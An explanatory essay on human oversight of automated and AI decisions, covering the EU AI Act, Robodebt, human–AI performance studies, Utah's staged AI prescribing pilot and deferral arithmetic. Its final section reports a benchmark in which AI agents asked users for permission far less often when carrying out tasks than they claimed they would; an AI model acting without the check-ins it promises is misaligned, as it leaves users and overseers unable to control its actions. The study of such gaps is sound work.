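A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

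None of this applies yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the final version entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product safety laws, such as those for medical devices.

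Regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. A company can easily show that its system has a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is much harder to show that overseers understand the system's limits well enough or recognise their own over-reliance on it. Training might make overseers aware of over-reliance without making them better at spotting wrong recommendations.

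### The case for a human overseer

Supporters of human oversight point out that rules can't anticipate everything. Suppose a benefits system stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant misses both because of an emergency operation. An official can see that the rule was never meant for this claimant, even if the form has no place to record the emergency.

Supporters of these laws also think that someone who loses a home or an income is entitled to explain their circumstances to a person with the power to change the decision. They think somebody has to answer for the result. A court can question an official about the reasons for a decision, and an employer can discipline an official who ignored the evidence.

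The arguments about hearings and responsibility don't depend on people being more accurate than machines. A society might reasonably accept a few more mistakes to give people a real right of appeal. But an overseer who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one can't offer much of a hearing, and it seems unfair to hold that person responsible for the machine's errors.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-known example of what can happen when a government removes human checks. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records to find people who had been overpaid. Before the scheme, staff normally investigated a mismatch themselves and could ask an employer for payroll records. From 2016, an automated system sent the claimant a letter instead, and the claimant had to explain the difference.

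If the claimant didn't provide enough detail, the system spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. But entitlement to benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reported no income. Averaging would assign the student A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those 13, and create a debt the student didn't owe.

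In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law.

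Many of the scheme's mistakes didn't show in its own results. Some people paid because they couldn't find payslips from years earlier, and each payment made the debt look genuine. The government did get some clear feedback. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging as early as 2017, but officials neither appealed nor stopped the practice.

Robodebt is good evidence for keeping people who gather missing facts, but weaker evidence for requiring a person to approve each decision. An official who only checked the computer's division by 26 would have approved almost every false debt, while a phone call to the employer could have prevented many of them.

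### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. A person may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. A nurse might give a drug because the software recommends it, even though the chart mentions an allergy, or might not check on a deteriorating patient because no alarm has sounded. People also sometimes rely too little on a system, as most of the bail judges did when they overruled a tool that ranked defendants better than they did.

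Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 policies and sorts them into three types. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others make explicit that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, for instance by requiring the overseer to understand the system.

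Green argues that all three types assume people are good at supervising algorithms, a skill that people mostly lack. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token human, though the SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed this loophole. Freedom to overrule the algorithm doesn't help if officials overrule it in the wrong cases. And there is little evidence that explanations or training give people the skill they need. Working conditions can make supervision worse. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's remark that when companies review automated bans on email accounts, the reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule.

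Green also argues that these policies can do harm by making a bad algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about the algorithm's accuracy by saying that a person always has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person is likely to take the blame instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that built it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best general evidence on how well people work with AI. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what oversight laws require.

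People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores on a task typically vary by 10 percentage points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with:

- where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations;
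- where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

People tend to make better decisions with advice from an AI, but when an AI is already more accurate than people, having a person oversee it tends to lower its accuracy. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so it may now be more accurate than people on more decisions.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, in which participants either spotted fake hotel reviews or identified birds in photographs. The last column below shows how accurate a person could have been by choosing the right answer whenever they or the AI had it, assuming that the person's errors were unrelated to the AI's.

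| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

On the hotel reviews, a perfect overseer would have raised the AI's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the participants lowered it by four. Under the same assumption, the AI would be right in about 69% of the cases where it and the participant disagreed, so participants who trusted their own judgement in those cases would usually have been wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI.

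Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging because Article 14 strongly emphasizes helping people interpret a system's output.

These experiments test only part of the case for oversight. They measured performance on a set task, so they provide little evidence about fairness or accountability. A participant who sees only a photograph of a bird cannot discover the kind of unusual fact an official might learn from a phone call. The results also varied widely between experiments.

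### Overseers who find out whether they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that most of the experiments had given people no chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only ten included a version in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 questions, with no practice.

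With feedback, people and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations, but without it they did 0.17 standard deviations worse. Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers.

| Experiments with AI explanations | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.30 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 |

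This might be because an explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people learn to spot misleading explanations only when they find out which answers were wrong.

The evidence is tentative because the +0.30 estimate is based on only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the finding fits the earlier experiment on trust in AI advisers, in which people who never saw the correct answers relied on a consistently wrong model about as much as on a consistently right one.

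Berger and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism about human oversight, but it gives reason for pessimism about overseeing decisions with poor feedback. They note that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and an overseer of bail or child protection decisions can't get the correct answer after each case.

### Rejecting the wrong advice

The naval game in which players commanded five aircraft shows how delay can mislead an overseer. Parakh and Feigh found that the score depended mostly on when players sent aircraft to defend their own carrier. The defence adviser recommended sending them in a group as soon as the enemy appeared, but players scored best when they waited and sent them gradually. The other adviser recommended attacking early, but the timing of the attack affected the score much less.

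After a bad game, players often delayed their next attack but did not change their defence. In effect, they rejected the advice that had done little harm and left the more important mistake uncorrected.

Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in players' strategy and did not analyse the questionnaires about what players thought of each adviser. Some players may have held back aircraft out of caution, without blaming anyone. The "best" defence was only the one that scored highest in these games.

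Even so, the result illustrates the central difficulty with requiring human oversight of judgement calls. An overseer has to learn which recommendations to reject, usually with only the same late, ambiguous and incomplete feedback that made the decision hard to automate.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 50 are wrong, and the true outcome becomes known in one case out of ten. The overseer will hear about roughly five of the errors, perhaps two years later. If those five have different causes, the overseer will learn almost nothing from them about what to look for. An overseer who approves everything without reading it will be right 95% of the time, and the few known outcomes may not be enough to distinguish that person from a careful colleague.

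The feedback can also be one-sided. Courts never learn how the people they jail would have behaved if released, so a judge who overrules a tool may learn that releasing someone was a mistake, but never that jailing someone was.

Overseers can judge a recommendation much better when they can check it against facts available at the time, without waiting for the outcome. Hotline workers in Allegheny County could often tell that a score was faulty because they had the family's original records, and a payslip could disprove a Robodebt demand. A person is therefore better suited to checking whether the system used correct facts than to judging whether a 30% risk should have been 20%.

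Appeals can bring in facts of this kind, because the person affected often knows something the system doesn't. But people appeal only against decisions that hurt them, so someone wrongly rated as safe won't appeal. Those who are hurt will appeal only if they know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

### Making institutions justify a system first

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to the institution that wants to use the algorithm. This would happen in two stages, both before the system is in use:

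1. The agency has to justify using an algorithm for this decision at all. If it relies on human oversight as a safeguard, it must present evidence that people can do the job.
2. The public, or a body that represents it, reviews the justification and can refuse permission.

Under this proposal, an agency with a bail tool would have to test how its staff use the tool and show that their overrides improve decisions. A promise that staff would correct the tool's errors would not be enough. If the overrides made decisions worse, the agency would have to change the process or give up the tool.

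Robodebt is a strong argument for such a review. The scheme's basic flaw was legal and arithmetical, and government lawyers had identified part of it before the launch. Outsiders who saw how the averaging worked could have found the student's false debt by hand. An agency determined to go ahead might still hide unwelcome advice, so the review would depend on outsiders being able to examine the system themselves.

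One objection to the evidence against overseers is that many experiments don't give participants enough information to identify the right answer, so even an ideally rational person would fail. Berger and colleagues cite this argument from Hullman and others. It is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it does little to defend the laws, because real overseers often lack that information too.

Another reply is that institutions could combine judgements that people and AI make separately. This has a better record than having a person decide after seeing the AI's answer, as happened in most of the experiments. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different kinds of errors. An agency could do something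 similar by having officials record their own view before they see the score. But the study used written case descriptions, and researchers could check the diagnoses against known answers. In a bail case, nobody would know how much weight to give the official's view and how much to give the score.

Green's proposal could also protect a bad status quo. Human decision-makers have rarely had to prove that they make good decisions, so a strict test for algorithms alone might block a flawed tool that would still improve on current practice. In the Colorado trial, social workers who saw a risk score seem to have protected children better than those who didn't see one. A review could allow for this by comparing the proposed system with current practice instead of with perfection.

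The hardest problem is that the agency may not have good evidence before it uses the system. Its past records can have the usual defects, and a laboratory test of its overseers needs cases with known answers, which the agency may not have. Reviewers can catch illegal schemes, faulty arithmetic and untested promises of oversight before the system is used. But for many judgement calls, they could reasonably approve only a limited trial or a staged handover with checks at each stage.

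## Prescribing without a doctor's visit, handed over in stages

Utah is trying a staged handover with acne prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system began prescribing for adults in the state without a doctor's appointment. Patients pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that they receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate.

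The system chooses only from a list of approved treatments, all applied to the skin, and doesn't cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients who need other drugs, or who aren't improving, go to a human clinician. Feedback is also much better than in bail or child protection because acne is visible and changes within weeks or months, and getting the treatment wrong seldom does serious harm.

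### The terms of the pilot

The company describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes the sampling as weekly.)

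To move up a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes certain state rules for twelve months. It explicitly does not endorse the technology, and it forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. The company also sends the state monthly reports on measures including patient numbers and outcomes, the office's director said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Utah can't waive federal law, however, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device that needed federal clearance.

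An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements carried mild risks.

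The state is now drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of meaningful review, which requires a licensed clinician to check "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives anything. Only the first stage of the acne pilot would meet that definition.

### What an error-free run can prove

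Suppose the system makes a mistake in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing no mistakes in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

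So 100 perfect prescriptions are compatible with 300 mistakes in the next 10,000.

Utah's system passes if physicians agree with at least 95 of its first 100 prescriptions. With 5 disagreements, its long-run rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10%. A system that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time has about an 18% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 4% has about a 21% chance of failing. A hundred cases are enough to catch a bad system, but too few to reliably tell a fairly good one from a mediocre one.

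The rule about serious adverse events is a weak test. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients with no serious harm.

Harm that appears late is even harder to detect, because a patient counts towards n only after enough time has passed for the harm to show. The system could reach the third stage after 12 weeks. For a fault that took six months to hurt anyone, n would still be zero at that point, however many prescriptions the system had written. For example, if it treated a patient's spots and missed an early skin cancer beside them, the pilot might end before anyone found out.

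Then there are the mistakes that reviewers miss. If they notice a share s of the errors, a clean run gives a limit of roughly

p = 3 / (n × s)

With s at 50%, 100 clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 6%. With s at 10%, the limit rises to 30%, and it takes 500 clean cases to bring it down to 6%. A second physician helps if the two miss different things, but neither can see a mole that the photographs leave out. A physician who sees the AI's choice before forming a view may also be drawn towards it, and critics of oversight laws worry about this automation bias.

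Nolla Health says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If those are the same cases, the agreement rate is already known to within about half a percentage point, and more cases would hardly improve the estimate. How often the prescriptions clinicians agree with clear up patients' skin remains uncertain.

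The weekly check-ins with patients could help answer this, and they are probably the most valuable part of the pilot. But acne comes and goes by itself, and patients who see no improvement may stop paying and drop out of the data. Comparing the pilot's patients with similar patients who saw a doctor would be much more informative than just listing outcomes.

All these calculations assume that the system and its patients stay the same. If the company installs a new model after the hundredth patient, or accepts a new group of patients, the count should arguably start again. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the service may one day take patients as young as 13, and the current pilot will have no results for patients that young.

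### When a system should ask

A fixed number of reviewed cases treats every patient alike. A system could instead pass on only the cases it is unsure about, which is called deferral. The classic rule for this is named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters in the 1950s. Chow's rule is to pass a case on when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of asking:

P(error) × cost of an error > cost of asking

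Suppose the harm from a wrong acne prescription, in wasted months and sore skin, is valued at $400, and a physician's review costs $20. The system should refer a case to a physician whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20/400, or 5%. If that chance is 8%, the expected harm from prescribing is $32, so it should refer the case. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is $12, so it should prescribe.

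The rule works only if the system's probabilities can be trusted. Suppose the system estimates a 5% chance of error for each of 100 patients, and five of those prescriptions turn out to be wrong. Even with that match, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the company wouldn't know which side of the threshold these patients were on.

Expensive errors make this far harder. If a missed skin cancer costs $500,000, the system should refer the case to a doctor whenever the risk exceeds one in 25,000. It would take about 75,000 patients without a missed cancer to show that the risk in the cases it handles alone is that low. A confidence threshold for errors this rare and expensive therefore can't rest on the system's track record. Somebody has to set the rules in advance, for example by sending every patient with a changing mole to a doctor. Utah's pilot mostly works like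 this, with fixed limits on which drugs can be prescribed and what kind of acne can be treated.

### Allowing for the person's mistakes

In the example, Chow's rule treated the physician as always right. Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that also estimate where the person is likely to go wrong. The system passes a case on when

P(AI wrong) × cost of an error > cost of asking + P(person wrong) × cost of an error

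With the same costs and some invented error rates:

| Kind of case | AI wrong | Physician wrong | Expected cost if the AI decides | Expected cost if the physician decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acne | 3% | 4% | $12 | $36 |
| Rosacea, which can look like acne | 20% | 6% | $80 | $44 |
| Blurred photographs | 30% | 28% | $120 | $132 |

Chow's rule with a 5% threshold would send the physician both the rosacea and the blurred photographs. Learning to defer would send only the rosacea, because the physician can't see much in a blurred photograph either. The best response to a blurred photograph is to ask for another one, but neither rule includes that option unless somebody adds it. Developers often train the predictor and the deferral rule together, so that training focuses on the cases the model will keep.

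This requires more outcome data than Chow's rule does, because the developer needs to know how often physicians are wrong about each kind of case as well as how often the AI is. But each patient normally gets one treatment. If the AI would have chosen one cream and the physician prescribed another, the records show only how the physician's choice worked. Outcomes for the AI's choice are therefore missing in the cases where the two disagree, which are the only cases where it matters who decides.

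Using physicians' opinions in place of outcomes doesn't solve this, because the physician would then be right by definition and the method would revert to Chow's rule with an infallible doctor. Where both creams are reasonable, the company could assign one at random and see which patients did better. Random assignment would be easy to justify for mild acne but very hard to justify for bail decisions.

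Deferral also makes the data less useful over time, because once physicians see only the difficult cases, there is no new evidence of how well they would handle the easy ones. The 10% sample in Utah's last stage could fill this gap if the physicians wrote their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

### Why a sensible reviewer may stop checking

Learning to defer usually takes the person's accuracy as given. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, instead treat checking as work that a person may decide isn't worth doing. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If the worker hands it over, the chance of success is

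p = pₐ + (1 − pₐ) × φ(s) × p_w

Here pₐ is the AI's accuracy, p_w is the worker's own accuracy, s is the effort the worker puts into checking, and φ(s) is the chance of finding an error with that effort. The worker redoes any task in which they find an error. More effort exposes more errors, with diminishing returns.

The worker and the institution want slightly different things. In the illustration that Huang and colleagues use, a success is worth 8 points to the worker and 14 to the institution, a failure costs them 6 and 12, and the institution feels only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If doing the task by hand costs 2.5 points of effort, the results are:

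| What the worker does | Success rate | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Hands it over without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Hands it over and checks, with a good eye for errors | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is good at spotting errors will check the AI's work, and everyone gains. If a worker's checks rarely find anything, checking isn't worth the effort, so the worker hands the task to the AI unchecked. The institution then ends up worse off than it was without the AI, even though nobody is lazy or biased.

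The change can also be sudden. With these numbers, a poor checker will do the whole task by hand if that takes 1.3 points of effort, but will hand all of it over if it takes 1.5, and the success rate will drop from 75% to 65%.

A more accurate AI gives people less reason to check it. In this example, the worker with the good eye stops checking once the AI is right about 94% of the time, whereas the institution would want some checking until about 99%. The units are arbitrary, so the figures aren't forecasts, but the gap is plausible for any reviewer who has just approved a long run of good prescriptions. Huang and colleagues find that changing the workers' incentives can help or backfire, depending on the details. Their model is theoretical, though illustrated with real data, so it shows that over-delegation can be rational but not how common it is.

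### Corrections that hide errors

Diligent reviewers create a different problem. They fix the AI's mistakes, and the finished work then makes the AI look better than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If reviewers catch and fix a share c of the errors,

delivered quality = raw quality + (1 − raw quality) × c

In Azevedo's example, the agent's record shows that 67% of its work is right before review. Reviewers fix 70% of the rest, so 90% of the delivered work is right. Judging the agent by the delivered work would therefore overstate its competence by 35%.

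Masking also hides decline in the agent's performance. Suppose reviewers fix 90% of errors and the agent's raw quality falls from 90% to 80%. Its error rate has doubled, but delivered quality only slips from 99% to 98%. If a manager then removed the reviewers, delivered quality would fall to 80%.

In the first stage in Utah, physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so a clean record on adverse events is little evidence of what the AI would have done alone. The rate at which physicians agree with the AI does measure its own decisions, at least as physicians judge them, so the company and the state need to keep the AI's original prescriptions, along with every change. The second stage provides the first evidence of how patients fare without a physician's prior approval.

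The same arithmetic shows how much review a quality target needs:

share of cases to review = (target − raw quality) / ((1 − raw quality) × c)

Azevedo gives the example of an agent that is right 55% of the time, with reviewers who fix 65% of the errors they look at. They have to review at least 85% of the work to raise accuracy to 80%. If an AI is right 95% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, reviewing every case raises accuracy to 98.5%, so a 99% target is out of reach with this kind of review. Reviewing a random 10% of cases raises accuracy to only 95.35%. A sample that small can help reveal that something has gone wrong, but it does very little to protect individual patients.

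Azevedo's evidence comes mostly from simulations, and real reviewers may not catch a constant share of errors, but the basic point follows from the arithmetic alone.

### Agents that say they would ask

A system that is supposed to defer to a person also has to do so when needed. Many general-purpose AI agents now send emails, edit files and buy things for people, and they decide when to check with the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios of this kind, in which the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

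In one scenario, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the bin is harmless because the user can restore it for 30 days, but deleting it permanently is more serious. The benchmark contains 48 such pairs, each designed to differ in one respect, such as whether the action can be undone or whether the user asked for it.

The models were first shown an action and asked what they would do. Then, for 48 of the scenarios, they were given simulated tools and had to carry out the task. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was doing the work, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be because the models with tools didn't see the proposed action and could choose a milder one. Even so, a company that tested its agent with a questionnaire would badly overestimate how often the agent would stop to ask.

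Good scores on the questionnaire were also misleading because a crude rule could achieve them. Three computer science students had labelled the scenarios, and Pochampally wrote a rule that looked for certain risky words. It agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet it changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it mostly ignored the differences that should have mattered. Across five equivalent wordings of the question, the rate at which one small model chose to act varied by as much as 52.5 percentage points, although Claude Opus 4.8's rate varied by only 4.2.

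The students often disagreed about when an agent should ask, and all three labels matched in only 79 scenarios, so it is hard to say that a particular model asks too little. The gap between a model's statements and its actions is firmer evidence, because it compares the model with itself.

The models did far better on cases where a written policy settled the answer, with the three tested scoring between 97.3% and 100%. This supports setting explicit limits, like Utah's list of approved creams, over relying on an agent to recognise when a case is beyond its ability. But written limits cover only the dangers people anticipated, so the agent would still have to recognise new ones by itself.
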